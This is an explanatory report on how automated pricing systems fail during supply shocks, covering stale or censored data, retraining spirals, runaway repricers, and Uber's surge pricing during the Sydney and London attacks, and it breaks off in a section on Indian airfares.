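# Failure design for automated pricing systems: detecting unreliable data, stopping the model and rolling back

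## How automated pricing works and what data it needs

An automated pricing system is software that sets or recommends prices from data. The simplest kind applies rules set by the seller, such as staying ten cents below the cheapest rival. More complex kinds use a statistical model or machine learning to estimate how customers will respond to a price. Airlines, hotels and ride-hailing firms routinely use such software, and retailers have adopted it too. *The dos and don’ts of dynamic pricing in retail*, a guide by the consultancy McKinsey from the Covid-19 pandemic, describes Amazon repricing millions of items, as often as every few minutes.

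Automated pricing software keeps producing prices as long as it has inputs, even if they no longer describe the market. Failure design prepares a seller to notice that the data has gone bad or the market has changed, stop or limit the software, charge sensible prices in the meantime, and put its models and sales back in order afterwards. The hardest test is a supply shock, a sudden fall in what a seller can sell or a sudden rise in what it costs to supply. Where a failure begins depends on how prices are set.

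### From data to price and back

Automated pricing systems set prices using feeds, which are streams of input data such as stock levels, costs and competitors' prices. The inputs vary by industry. Uber's app shows riders an upfront fare before they book, which Uber says is based on estimated trip time and distance, demand patterns for the route at that hour, tolls, taxes and fees. *Delta Uses AI to Set Personalised Prices for Some Flights* (Jackson, 2025) reports that the Israeli startup Fetcherr trains its pricing model on Delta Air Lines' past bookings, flight schedules and seat availability, and adds outside data such as weather and market trends.

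A demand model then uses the feeds to forecast how much customers will buy at each possible price, and a program called an optimiser searches for the price with the highest expected profit. *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) describes these as two stages, often handled by separate teams. The machine-learning team estimates the demand parameters from past prices and quantities, and the optimisation team takes those estimates as given and maximises profit. This handover is a weak point because the optimiser treats a bad estimate of price sensitivity the same way as a good one, and the resulting price looks just as precise.

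Business rules come next. They may round the price, keep it above cost, hold it within price limits, or require a person to approve it. McKinsey recommends that merchants approve most of the changes an algorithm proposes, and Delta presents Fetcherr's software as support for its own pricing analysts. The price then goes live. Amazon tells sellers on its *Automate pricing* page to expect most updates within 15 minutes, but to allow up to an hour after they change a rule. Consumer Reports' *Different Prices for the Same Ride* quotes Uber as saying that its ride prices change "nearly every second".

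The seller fits each new model to records of how customers responded to earlier prices, so a pricing error can distort later models even after its cause is gone. Even without such errors, the records are incomplete because they miss customers who came after the stock had run out (censored demand). *Hierarchical Empirical-Bayes Forecasting of Sparse Counts with Exposure* (2026) points out that past airline bookings can understate what travellers wanted for this reason.

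*Practical Marketplace Optimization at Uber Using Causally-Informed Machine Learning* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes a working loop of this kind, though the loop sets weekly budgets for driver and rider incentives rather than fares. A neural network, fitted on both experiments and historical records, predicts the coming week's supply, demand and business results for each region. The budget is one of its inputs, so engineers can estimate the effect of a change by rerunning the forecast with a different budget. A second model smooths the predictions into curves on which extra spending never makes the result worse and each extra dollar adds less than the one before. An optimiser then divides a fixed total between cities and programmes. It keeps each budget between a floor and a ceiling, and a penalty discourages allocations far from a reference allocation.

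Chen and colleagues test their model for predictive accuracy, which is how close the forecast comes to the actual outcome, and causal accuracy, which is how well the model captures the effect of changing the budget. A model can have high predictive accuracy but low causal accuracy. For instance, larger cities get larger budgets, so a naive analysis would credit the budget with business that came from the city's size. Pricing from historical data carries the same risk. If a shop always raises prices in its busy season, its records will show high prices alongside high sales, and a model that doesn't account for the season will estimate that raising prices increases sales.

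### A shop in normal conditions

Later sections return to one small example. A shop sells a single product and can get as much of it as it wants at a unit cost of 8. At a price of p, customers want

q = 200 − 10p

units a day, so every increase of 1 in the price loses ten sales. Daily profit is the margin times the quantity, (p − 8)(200 − 10p).

| Price | Units sold | Margin per unit | Daily profit |
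|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 2 | 200 |
| 12 | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| 14 | 60 | 6 | 360 |
| 16 | 40 | 8 | 320 |
| 18 | 20 | 10 | 200 |

The best price is 14, at which the shop sells 60 units and makes a profit of 360. The slope of the profit curve, 280 − 20p, is zero at p = 14. For any straight demand line, the best price is halfway between the unit cost (here 8) and the price at which demand falls to zero (here 20).

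Price elasticity is the percentage change in quantity demanded when the price rises by one per cent. At a price of 14, a one per cent rise is 0.14, which loses 1.4 of the 60 sales, or about 2.3 per cent, so the elasticity is about −2.3. Elasticity varies along the demand line, from −1 at a price of 10 to −9 at a price of 18. An elasticity that the shop measured near its usual price would therefore be badly wrong near 18.

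A real shop would have to estimate the line relating price to daily sales. If it sold 80 units a day at 12 and 60 a day at 14, those two points would give a slope of −10 and determine the rest of the line. Sales vary from day to day, so the shop would need data from many days and at different prices. If it charged 14 every day for a year, it would record nearly 22,000 sales but couldn't estimate from them how many units it would sell at 15.

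### Rules, fitted models and experiments

Automated pricing systems differ mainly in how they deal with that gap in knowledge. A fixed-rule repricer ignores it. Automate Pricing, a free tool for sellers on Amazon's marketplace, is of this type. The seller picks a rule, and the tool changes the price when the rule's trigger occurs. According to Amazon, a rule can track the lowest price in the store, prices on other sites, or the Featured Offer, the prominent listing with the "Buy Now" button. Another rule tracks the seller's own sales and cuts the price of goods that aren't selling. The seller must set a minimum price and may set a maximum. If the seller sets no maximum, Amazon says the tool keeps the price from going significantly above recent prices.

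These rules don't require an estimate of demand. They need little data and are easy to explain, but they don't check whether that data is correct. If a rival mistakenly lists a product at a tenth of its usual price, a lowest-price rule can cut the seller's price to the minimum the seller has set.

Airlines are the standard example of pricing with a fitted demand model. *Counterfactual Optimal Action Trees (COAT)* (2026) notes that classical airline systems divide a limited number of seats among predefined fare classes and do not set prices directly. Analysts also used rules of thumb, such as adding 20 per cent to the fare once a flight is a quarter full (Constantin, *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes*, 2026). Newer models adjust fares continuously as their forecasts change. Delta uses one from Fetcherr, which by July 2025 priced about 3 per cent of the airline's domestic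 flights, with a target of 20 per cent by the end of that year.

Jackson interpreted Delta's system as estimating each customer's willingness to pay. Delta denies this and, The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2025) reported, told US senators that the model uses no personal data and recommends price cuts as well as increases. Travel Noire's *Could Airlines Be Charging You More* reports that the Federal Trade Commission ordered Delta, United and JetBlue on October 28, 2026 to describe their pricing tools and tests, but that the inquiry has not established that any of them bases prices on individual willingness to pay. The dispute has limited bearing on failure design because, with or without personal data, a model fitted on past bookings is reliable only to the extent that current conditions resemble past ones.

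A system that learns by experiment deliberately varies prices and observes the results. Ride-hailing firms do this on a large scale. *Left-Digit Bias at Lyft* (2023) uses 2019 data in which Lyft had randomised the price in about 10 per cent of sessions. Uber's *How do we learn what works best?* says that the company tries pricing changes on randomly selected riders and drivers, compares them with a control group, and runs city-wide pilots where the effects are likely to be complex.

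Riders share the same drivers, so a discount for half the riders in a city can take cars away from the other half. The control group then no longer shows what would have happened without the discount. One solution is a switchback experiment, in which the whole city alternates at random between the old pricing method and the new one, and analysts compare the periods. *Experimental Design For Causal Inference Through An Optimization Lens* (2024) describes the method using the example of Uber, which began testing surge-pricing algorithms for its shared-ride product in Boston and San Francisco in November 2017. A switchback typically runs for two to four weeks and yields hundreds of periods to compare.

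Few sellers have that much traffic. *Human-in-the-Loop Contextual Bandits for Short-Term Rental Dynamic Pricing* (2026) calculates how long a small holiday let would take to gather enough data for a bandit, an algorithm that tries several prices and shifts towards those that earn more. The bandit would need 200 or more booked nights to tell good prices from bad, which would take two to three years at five to eight booked nights a month. That is too slow for an owner to learn from scratch how guests behave in a shortage that lasts a fortnight.

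In practice, the types overlap. In *Learning Choice Model Trees for Feature-Based Multi-Product Pricing* (2026), a low-cost carrier in the Asia-Pacific region used a fitted model to set nine seat-selection fees together. The training data came from a randomised price experiment, and the researchers then tested the model's fees in another randomised experiment, which covered 48 markets over 23 weeks. Even so, a model fitted on experimental data describes the period of the experiment.

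### Missing, wrong or unfamiliar data

Missing or late data can make a pricing system fail. How much delay is acceptable depends on how fast the market moves. A ten-minute-old stock count is recent enough for most shops but useless to a firm that reprices every second. A Consumer Reports article quotes a post in which Uber wrote that even a small difference in how long the app takes to load can change the information behind a fare. Uber gave this as one reason why two riders may see different prices for the same trip. It is plausible that a fast system is sensitive to small delays, but this is a weak explanation for the gaps the investigation found. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on Uber, Lyft, and Algorithmic Pricing* (2026), the reporter Derek Kravitz puts the median gap between the highest and lowest price groups at 42 per cent, compared with about 50 per cent in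 the article, and mentions a correction for user errors.

Late data is hard to spot when the feed repeats its last value. Suppose the shop's unit cost rises to 12 while the cost feed still shows 8. The software keeps charging 14, and the shop earns 2 on each of 60 units, or 120 a day. At 16, the best price for the new cost, it would earn 160 a day.

Data can also be wrong even when it arrives on time. McKinsey gives the example of a retailer that underestimates the cost of shipping bulky goods. The margin then looks better than it is, and the algorithm may recommend a price cut that loses money. If the shop's true cost of 8 includes 4 for delivery and its records leave the delivery out, the software uses a cost of 4 and sets a price of 12. Sales rise to 80 units. The system reports a daily profit of 640, while the shop actually makes 320, which is 40 less than before. A manager who looked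 only at sales and reported profit would not notice the drop.

Finally, the data may be correct but describe conditions the model never learned. *Iterative Network Pricing for Ridesharing Platforms* (2023) gives the example of a trip that usually costs $20. The platform understands demand well around that price, but it may never have charged $10. It may have charged $30 only in bad weather or during special events, and those trips are little help in estimating what riders would pay on an ordinary day. Likewise, a model fitted on ordinary days is a poor guide to demand during a storm.

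Quick access to new data does not solve this problem. The Business Times' *Dynamic AI pricing could mean fewer cheap airline seats for travellers* reports that, during disruptions from the Middle East conflict, Fetcherr's software immediately took in oil prices, flight cancellations and competitors' exits, and repriced flights around the world. This is evidence that the inputs were fresh, but not that the model had a sound basis for predicting how travellers would respond to fares in those weeks.

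### A broken feed or a real shortage

These failures are harder to handle because different ones can look the same in the data. Suppose the shop's stock feed shows 20 units one morning, when the shop expects to sell 60. A delivery may have failed to arrive, or it may be in the storeroom but the feed has dropped the record.

If the shortage is real, keeping the price at 14 sells 20 units for a profit of 120 and turns away 40 customers. Raising the price to 18 would cut demand to 20 units and increase the profit to 200 (leaving aside, for now, whether customers would accept the rise or the law would allow it). If the feed is broken, the same rise loses 40 sales and cuts the profit from 360 to 200.

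A broken feed and a real shortage also call for different responses. If the feed is broken, the stock figure is wrong but the demand model is still sound, so the seller should ignore the figure, hold the price and fix the feed. If the shortage is real, the stock figure is correct but the demand model may be unreliable, because customers who fear that a product is running out may not behave as they did last month. A seller who mistakes one case for the other will rely on the wrong component.

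Accurate data can also mislead when prices affect what is being measured. *Anomalous supply shortages from dynamic pricing in on-demand mobility* (2020) links unusual swings in Uber's prices to collective action by drivers, because the pricing system can give them a reason to hold back supply. A count of available drivers would then be accurate, but the prices would have partly caused the shortage. The researchers compared Uber's price estimates with the number of passengers getting off planes at Reagan National Airport in Washington. Those counts came from outside the pricing system, so they could be used to check whether a jump in price had followed a jump in demand.

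## How a supply shock misleads a pricing model

A shortage limits what a seller can sell, and if it lasts, it also changes the sales records. A pricing model that learns from those records can set prices far too high or far too low, even when every stock figure is correct.

### Sales that stop at the stock level

Suppose deliveries to the shop fall to 30 units a day while customers still want 200 − 10p. The shop sells its stock or the quantity customers want, whichever is smaller:

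sales = min(30, 200 − 10p)

| Price | Customers want | Recorded sales | Customers turned away | Daily profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 75 | 30 | 45 | 135 |
| 14 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 180 |
| 15 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 210 |
| 16 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 240 |
| 17 | 30 | 30 | 0 | 270 |
| 18 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 200 |
| 19 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 110 |

The best price is 17, which just clears the stock. At any lower price the shop sells the same 30 units for less money, and at any higher price it leaves units on the shelf. (Profit counts the cost of the units sold, as before.)

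As the price rises from 14 to 17, demand falls from 60 to 30, yet recorded sales stay at 30. The shop would have turned away the customers who drop out anyway, so the sales records don't show the fall in demand. The damage depends on which part of the demand line the model re-estimates.

Suppose the model re-estimates the slope from sales of 30 units at each of the prices 14, 15, 16 and 17. The fitted line is flat, which implies that demand stays at 30 whatever the price. If that were true, each increase of 1 in the price would add 30 to profit, so the optimiser picks the highest price allowed. With a price limit of 19, each day the shop sells 10 units, makes a profit of 110 and leaves 20 units unsold despite the shortage.

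Suppose the model keeps its old slope of −10 and re-estimates only the level of demand, which takes less data. At a price of 14 it forecast 60 sales and the shop recorded 30, so the estimated line drops to 170 − 10p. Estimated demand reaches zero at 17, so the model's best price is 12.5, halfway between 17 and the unit cost of 8. The shop cuts its price during a shortage, sends 45 customers away and earns 135, half of what it would earn at 17.

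Overpricing tends to correct itself, because unsold stock reveals the true demand at that price. If the shop adds one day at 19 to its four days at 14 to 17 and refits the line by least squares, the slope becomes about −3.8 and the recommended price about 15.5. That is still too low, but the shop would earn about 225 a day. Underpricing produces no such evidence, because the shop sells out at 12.5 just as it did at 14.

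The shop can record whether the stock ran out, so that a sold-out day counts as demand of *at least* 30. It can also use the time of the last sale to estimate demand. If customers arrive evenly through the day, the shop sells out halfway through at a price of 14 and three-quarters of the way through at 16. Dividing 30 by those fractions gives 60 and 40, the true demand. But customers who fear a shortage don't arrive evenly. If they queue before opening and buy all the stock in the first of ten trading hours, the same calculation gives a demand of 300.

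### Late costs

A supply shock often raises costs before the shop runs out of stock. With ample stock, the shop's best price is halfway between its unit cost and 20, so every 1 of extra cost that hasn't reached the software leaves the price 0.50 too low. The daily profit lost is 2.5 times the square of the missing cost. If the cost feed lags by 4, as in the earlier example where the true cost was 12, profit falls short by 40 a day. If it lags by 8, the shortfall is 160 a day. The shop then pays 16 for each unit and sells 60 of them at 14, losing 120, when it could have earned 40 at a price of 18.

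The error also works in reverse when the shock ends. If the cost is back at 8 but the feed still shows 12, the software charges 16 and the shop earns 320 instead of 360, again a loss of 40. The price is now 2 higher than it would be with the correct cost, and a third of the customers stop buying.

A late cost feed does less harm when limited stock, rather than cost, determines the best price. With 30 units to sell each day, the best price is 17 at any unit cost up to 14, because a lower price would attract more customers than the shop could serve. A shop that prices to clear its stock can therefore tolerate an outdated cost figure for a while, but it relies heavily on an accurate stock count.

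### Rivals that sell out

Competitors' prices become misleading in a shortage because the cheapest sellers tend to run out first. Suppose the shop follows a fixed rule of charging 0.10 less than its cheapest rival, and three rivals charge 14.10, 15 and 18. The shop charges 14. When the cheapest rival sells out and its listing disappears, the rule raises the shop's price to 14.90. When the next one sells out, the price rises to 17.90. The rivals' average listed price has risen from 15.70 to 18, although none of them has changed its price.

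The rule's price is fairly close to the right answer of 17 here only because the last rival charged 18. If that rival had charged 25, the shop would have charged 24.90 and sold nothing.

Other ways of handling the missing listing cause different pricing errors. If the feed repeats the rival's last known price, the shop keeps its own price at 14 to undercut a rival that has nothing to sell. If the feed records the missing price as zero, the rule drops the shop's price to its minimum. Sellers should therefore store "out of stock" as a separate value and decide in advance what the rule does when no rival is left.

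A fitted demand model has a related problem if it learned how the shop's sales respond to rivals' prices while every rival had stock. A rival that sells out sends its customers elsewhere, much as if it had raised its price beyond what they would pay, and the training data contains no comparable case. If the system keeps using the rival's last price, the model forecasts normal demand on a day when the shop may have twice its usual number of customers.

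### Prices outside the records

To clear 30 units the shop must charge 17, but it may never have charged more than 14. Suppose its records show 80 sales a day at 12 and 60 a day at 14. The line 200 − 10p passes through both points. So does a curve with a constant price elasticity of about −1.87:

q = 60 × (14/p)^1.87

At a price of 13, the line predicts 70 sales and the curve about 69, a difference that ordinary daily variation would hide. But in a shortage, the line gives a stock-clearing price of 17 and the curve gives 20.3. If the shop charges 20.3 and the line is right, it sells nothing.

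Both formulas fit the sales at 12 and 14 perfectly, so more data at those prices wouldn't show which one is right. The shop needs observations at higher prices, which it has little reason to collect in normal times.

Demand may also change in a shock. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, the law firm Burges Salmon (2020) warned that training data may not go back as far as the last comparable event, if there was one. It was writing about AI in general and had no pricing data, but one of its examples is relevant to sales records. A system may mistake a surge of customers for a denial-of-service attack, a flood of traffic meant to knock a site offline, and slow down or shut down. Burges Salmon also notes that the online grocer Ocado suspended all orders for a time. A seller's order records for such days would show no sales when demand was at its highest.

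### Retraining on shortage data

Retraining is the usual remedy for a model that no longer fits the market, but in a shortage it can make the price worse. Take the shop's model that re-estimates only the level of demand, and suppose it does so every night from that day's sales. On the first night it cuts the price from 14 to 12.5. The shop sells out again, and the same 30 sales at a lower price imply an even lower level of demand. The next prices are 11.75 and 11.38. In general,

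next price = (11 + current price) / 2

so every refit closes half the remaining distance to 11. At a price of 11 the estimated line is 140 − 10p, which predicts 30 sales, and the shop records 30 sales. The forecast is perfect, so a test that only compared forecasts with sales would find nothing wrong. Meanwhile 90 customers a day want the product, 60 of them leave without it, and the shop earns 90 instead of 270.

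This model recovers quickly when deliveries resume. On the first day with enough stock, the shop sells 90 units at 11, the estimated level returns to 200 and the price returns to 14. A model that averages over a longer period recovers more slowly, though the loss may be small. If the shop had held its price at 14 throughout, and 20 of the 60 days in the model's training data had been shortage days, average sales would be 50 and the model would recommend 13.5. The shop would lose only 2.50 a day, because profit changes little near the best price.

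Errors in the slope can cost much more, even when the shop never runs out and every record is accurate. Suppose that during a shock the unit cost rises to 11 and hoarding adds 30 units to demand at every price. The best price is then 17, and the shop sells 60 units a day, the same number it sold at 14 before the shock. A model trained on both periods, with nothing marking the hoarding, estimates a slope of zero because sales were the same at both prices, so it raises the price to its limit. By then the hoarding has stopped, and at a limit of 19 the shop sells 10 units a day. Rolling back therefore includes labelling such periods or keeping them out of the data used to train later models.

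### The spiral-down effect

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses this kind of loop mathematically for an airline that sells the same seats at a high fare and a low fare. The airline uses past high-fare sales to set its protection level, the number of seats it holds back for high-fare customers. It overlooks that some people who would pay the high fare will buy the low fare if they can get it.

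If the airline releases a few more low-fare seats, some flexible customers switch to them and high-fare sales fall. The airline's forecast of high-fare demand then falls too, so it protects fewer seats for high-fare customers on the next flight and releases still more at the low fare. Cooper and colleagues show that high-fare sales, protection levels and revenue can all decline systematically in this way. The system combines a forecast with a standard formula and uses no machine learning in the modern sense.

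A conference abstract of the same title, by Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004), contains a worked example. A plane has 100 seats, and the fares are 1 and 0.7. The airline uses Littlewood's rule, a standard result in revenue management, which holds a seat back as long as its expected revenue at the high fare exceeds the certain revenue from the low fare. With these fares, the chance of selling the seat at the high fare must be above 70 per cent. The protection level is therefore the 30th percentile of high-fare demand, from the formula

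P(high-fare demand ≤ protection level) = 1 − 0.7/1 = 0.3

The airline believes that about 75 low-fare customers will arrive first, followed by about 75 high-fare customers. If high-fare arrivals are random (Poisson) with that average, their 30th percentile is 70, so the airline protects 70 seats for them. In reality, the first 50 or so customers will pay only the low fare. About 50 flexible customers come next and take the low fare if it is available, and the last 50 or so buy only high-fare tickets. The best protection level is 95, because it stops low-fare sales before the flexible customers arrive.

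Protecting 70 seats is a stable mistake, but the result gets worse once the airline starts learning. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that began by protecting all 100 seats and then updated the protection level from its high-fare sales after every flight. In ten simulated runs, the protection level fell to the worst possible value. A full plane earns 98.5 with 95 high-fare passengers and 70 with none.

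Censoring is part of the cause. On a full flight, the airline cannot sell more high-fare tickets than the seats it has left for them, so its sales records understate high-fare demand on strong days. Airlines correct their records for this, a step called unconstraining. But according to the 2004 abstract, the spiral can occur even when the airline counts the high-fare customers it turned away. Those counts still omit flexible customers who bought low-fare tickets, and the number of such customers depends on the protection level the airline chose. Correcting for stockouts therefore isn't enough if the model's assumptions about how customers choose are also wrong.

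The result depends on a specific error about customers, so not every retrained model will spiral. The simulated runs also cover 2,000 flights, more than five years of daily departures. The shop's price gets most of the way to its worst level in three nights because the model refits from a single day's sales. A seller can slow such a spiral by giving each new day less weight, but that also slows the model's response to a real change in the market.

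### Learning from sold-out days

A learning algorithm can do much better if it takes the stock into account. *Dynamic Pricing with Adversarially-Censored Demands* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a seller who receives a different quantity of a perishable product each day. One example is a shop that sells a nearby farm's sweetsops, a tropical fruit that keeps for two to four days. Each day the shop sees how much fruit has arrived, sets a price and records its sales. It never learns how many customers it turned away, and whatever it doesn't sell spoils.

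Demand on day t is

d = a − bp + N

where a and b are fixed but unknown and N is random noise that averages zero. The seller observes only min(stock, d). "Adversarial" means that the deliveries can follow any sequence at all, including one that someone has chosen in advance to make learning hard. Xu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total revenue lost compared with a seller who knows the demand curve and the noise distribution and sets the best price for each day's stock.

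The C20CB algorithm charges random prices between zero and the maximum for the first √T days, where T is the total number of days, and uses those days to estimate a and b. The estimate relies on the fact that a shop with 30 units can always tell whether demand reached 20, even though it cannot tell whether demand was 40 or 60.

To apply the method to the shop's numbers without noise, suppose the shop has 30 units every day and charges random prices between 0 and 20. Sales are at least 10 when the price is 19 or less, which is 95 per cent of the time, and at least 20 when the price is 18 or less, which is 90 per cent of the time. The difference of 5 percentage points corresponds to a price difference of 1, so cutting the price by 1 brings in 10 more customers. The slope is therefore −10, and since demand is 20 at a price of 18, the level is 200. The shop has recovered its full demand line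 even though it sold out on most days.

In the second stage, C20CB learns the noise distribution while it sells. It works with the slope of the revenue curve, which is zero at the best price. For each of a set of candidate prices it keeps an estimate of that slope and a margin of error, and it charges the highest price whose margin includes zero. If none does, it usually takes the price whose margin comes closest to zero. When every estimate is clearly positive, it charges a/2b, the best price when stock is plentiful. (There is no unit cost in the formula because the seller has already received the fruit and maximises revenue.)

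Days with different stock can provide information about the same part of the noise distribution. For example, the shop's stock is 10 units below average demand when it has 30 units at a price of 16, and also when it has 50 units at a price of 14.

Xu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, regret grows roughly in proportion to √T, whatever the sequence of deliveries. Over a hundred times as many days, the total loss is about ten times as large, so the average daily loss shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can do substantially better, even when it sees all demand, so they conclude that censoring does not make pricing much harder by this measure.

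The conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Demand must be linear in price, with bounded noise that has the same distribution at every price. The theorem doesn't cover the shop example, which has no noise. Demand at the highest permitted price must also always be below the stock. With 30 units a day, the shop meets that condition only if it is allowed to charge more than 17. If its price is capped at 16, it sells out every day at every price it can charge, and no method could tell from its sales whether demand is 200 − 10p or 250 − 10p. A seller under such a cap needs other evidence of demand, such as a waiting list or searches for the product.

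Zhang, Wang and Luo (2026) argue in *Optimal Nonparametric Dynamic Pricing with Censored Demand and Adversarial Inventory* that these conditions largely remove the problem of censoring. If demand is always visible at the top of the price range, the seller can observe it at two high prices and draw the demand line through those points. The shop could charge 18 and 19, record 20 and 10 sales, and calculate demand at other prices from those figures.

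Their own algorithm, Threshold-UCB, requires only that expected sales never rise with price. For each price, it estimates the chance that demand exceeds 10 units, 20 units and so on. A day with 30 units in stock counts towards the estimates for 10 and 20 but not for 50. The algorithm calculates expected sales by adding up these chances as far as today's stock level. It then adds a margin for uncertainty, which gives rarely used prices another trial, and picks the price with the highest estimated revenue.

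The more general method learns more slowly. Its regret grows roughly as T^(2/3), and Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can beat that rate under such weak assumptions. For 10,000 days, ignoring constants, √T is 100 and T^(2/3) is about 460. Threshold-UCB had the lowest average regret in 46 of 48 simulated markets. The other two met C20CB's conditions.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a method that treats recorded sales as demand, as the shop did. This method underestimates revenue when stock increases. If the shop had charged 14 throughout the shortage and then received 100 units, the method would still predict 30 sales at 14, although 60 customers would buy. The Kaplan–Meier estimator, a standard tool for censored data, also did worse than Threshold-UCB. Its usual guarantee requires the censoring to be independent of earlier results, but a seller who is learning about demand sets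 prices in response to past sales.

A third paper, *Nonparametric Contextual Pricing and Inventory Learning under Censored Demand* (2026), similarly concludes that, under its model of demand, sellers who choose both price and stock can learn from the visible part of censored sales alone.

A shortage is still unsafe for an automated learner, because both C20CB and Threshold-UCB assume that the relation between price and demand stays the same over time, and hoarding breaks that assumption. Xu and colleagues say that fixed values of a and b may not hold in many real settings. The simulations also ran for 10,000 rounds, which is 27 years for a shop that changes its price once a day. Over that horizon, C20CB would charge random prices for the first 100 days, which few shops could do during a shortage. The work's practical value is more modest. It shows that a seller should record the stock level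 with every sale, so that whoever fits the next model can tell whether sales were low because stock ran out or because demand was weak.

### Two repricers that follow each other

Prices can also rise out of control without a demand model. In April 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen reported that two Amazon sellers had priced new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology textbook, in the millions of dollars. When a member of his laboratory looked for the book, used copies started at $35.54 and the cheaper new copy cost $1,730,045.91.

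Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, followed the listings for over a week and worked out both rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's. One full cycle therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

This is a rise of almost 27 per cent a day, which doubles the price about every three days. The higher price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. The next day profnath cut its price to $106.23, and bordeebook soon followed at $134.97, again 1.27059 times as much. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports that profnath had noticed the problem.

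Each rule makes some sense for a seller whose rivals set their prices independently. Eisen supposed that profnath had the book and wanted to be the cheapest by a small margin. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its better customer ratings to attract a buyer. Bordeebook would then have had to buy profnath's copy to fill the order, so it needed to charge more than profnath did. Eisen's account includes no confirmation from either seller, but the effect on prices doesn't depend on their motives. If two sellers each set their price as a multiple of the other's, prices will rise without limit if the product of the multipliers is above 1. If the product is below 1, prices will fall until one seller reaches its minimum. Two sellers who each undercut the other by 1 per cent would halve their prices in about 35 cycles.

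Both sellers used fixed rules and accurate, up-to-date data, but each seller's price was based largely on the other's, and neither price depended on whether anyone bought the book. Eisen observed that neither algorithm had a built-in check on whether its price was sensible.

Only two new copies of the book were on offer, an extreme case of scarcity. A third new copy at a price set by a person would probably have stopped the climb, because profnath would have had to undercut it to remain the cheapest. When a shortage removes most sellers from a market, it can also remove those who set prices by hand, leaving a few repricers that base their prices on each other's.

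The same fault would be more dangerous in faster software. At one cycle a day, the price would take about 51 days to climb from $134.97 to its peak, so the two sellers may have missed the climb for that long. If each seller's software had responded within 15 minutes, the climb would have taken about 25 hours.

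## Automated prices in emergencies: harm, backlash and the law

The runaway textbook price hurt few people, since anyone who saw it could choose not to buy the book. Automated pricing became a public issue when prices jumped for people who urgently needed a ride or a flight. In the best-documented cases, the software measured a real shortage and raised the price, as its owners had designed it to. These cases show little sign of bad data.

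### Uber during the Sydney siege

On 15 December 2014 a gunman took hostages in a café in Sydney's central business district. Police closed roads and stopped some trains after the alert at about 9.45 a.m., according to The Independent, and banks and other businesses sent their staff home, so many people wanted a ride out at the same time. Uber's surge pricing, which multiplies the normal fare when requests exceed the available cars, quadrupled fares. SiliconANGLE (2014) gives the example of a ride whose price rose from A$25 to A$100, about US$82.

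Several hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney account defended the higher fares, tweeting that they had gone up to encourage more drivers to come online (Netimperative, 2014). An hour later, after widespread criticism, Uber announced free rides out of the district, according to The Irish Times' *Uber in trouble after price increases during Sydney siege*. It also refunded the surge fares riders had already paid.

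Uber gave two accounts of how quickly it acted. In a statement quoted by TNW (2014), the company claimed it capped the surge as soon as it became aware of the situation. Eight days after the siege began, Curran (2014) wrote on Uber's behalf in *An Apology*: "We didn't stop surge pricing immediately. This was the wrong decision." The second account is more credible because admitting the delay was against Uber's interest, and the earlier tweet shows that staff knew about the siege while they were still defending the higher fares.

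These accounts do not suggest a data fault. Requests had outstripped cars, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Uber jacked up prices during Sydney hostage crisis* describes the algorithm as responding "as designed". But a count of requests looks much the same whether people are leaving a concert or fleeing a gunman. The software had no input to distinguish the two, so it measured demand correctly and still set a price that Uber soon disowned. Curran promised a standard global policy for emergencies.

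### London Bridge

Uber responded faster on 3 June 2017, when three attackers drove a van into pedestrians on London Bridge and then stabbed people nearby, killing eight. The fact-checking site Snopes reconstructed most of the timeline, and International Business Times reported when Uber stopped surge pricing across central London.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Just after 10 p.m. | The attack begins |
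| 10.28 p.m. | Police post a first warning on Twitter |
| 10.37 p.m. | Ambulance service planners tell people to avoid the area |
| 10.50 p.m. | Uber suspends surge pricing around the attack |
| About 11.40 p.m. | Uber suspends it across central London |
| 3.58 a.m. | Police publish a first statement on their website |

It is less clear when surge pricing began that night. According to Snopes, a surge was already under way at the time of the attack, which would not be unusual on a Saturday night. One rider, quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Lower than low'*, complained on Twitter of a fare at 2.1 times the normal level. Without a record of the multiplier through the evening, it's impossible to say how much of that increase the attack caused, but the evidence again fits a system working as designed.

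The day after the attack, Uber claimed in *London Bridge Attack* (Elvidge, 2017) that it had suspended surge pricing "immediately" on hearing of the incident. Uber also told Snopes that it had acted before the first police statement. It did act before the police published a statement on their website, but 22 minutes after they had tweeted. International Business Times reports that Uber's staff learned of the attack from the BBC. The suspension therefore depended on somebody at Uber following the news, and it came about 50 minutes after the attack began.

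The area covered also mattered, because people who had run or walked out of the first zone could still have faced surge fares for another 50 minutes. Uber made rides from around the affected area free and says it completed the refunds on 4 June. Refunds could not help anyone who saw a doubled fare, decided it was too much and stayed where they were.

Uber suspended surge pricing after the Westminster and Manchester attacks in 2017. It did so again that September after a bombing at Parsons Green station in London, and promised to refund all journeys from the area. The company told International Business Times that it usually turns surge pricing off within a few minutes of learning what has happened. So by 2017 Uber had a routine, but the software still raised fares first and a person stopped it afterwards. Uber did not answer when Snopes asked whether it had changed its policies after Sydney.

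### Indian airfares during IndiGo's cancellations

In December 2025 the shortage came from a competitor, IndiGo, India's largest airline, which cancelled so many flights that thousands of people were stranded. *India orders airlines to cap fares amid IndiGo traffic chaos* (Fatimah, 2025) reports that the worst day was Friday 5 December, when IndiGo cancelled more than 1,000 flights. Wolters Kluwer's *When Competition Failed Its Stress Test* notes that the aviation regulator found that IndiGo had broken rules meant to prevent such a crisis, but temporarily relaxed some limits on its pilots' duty hours.

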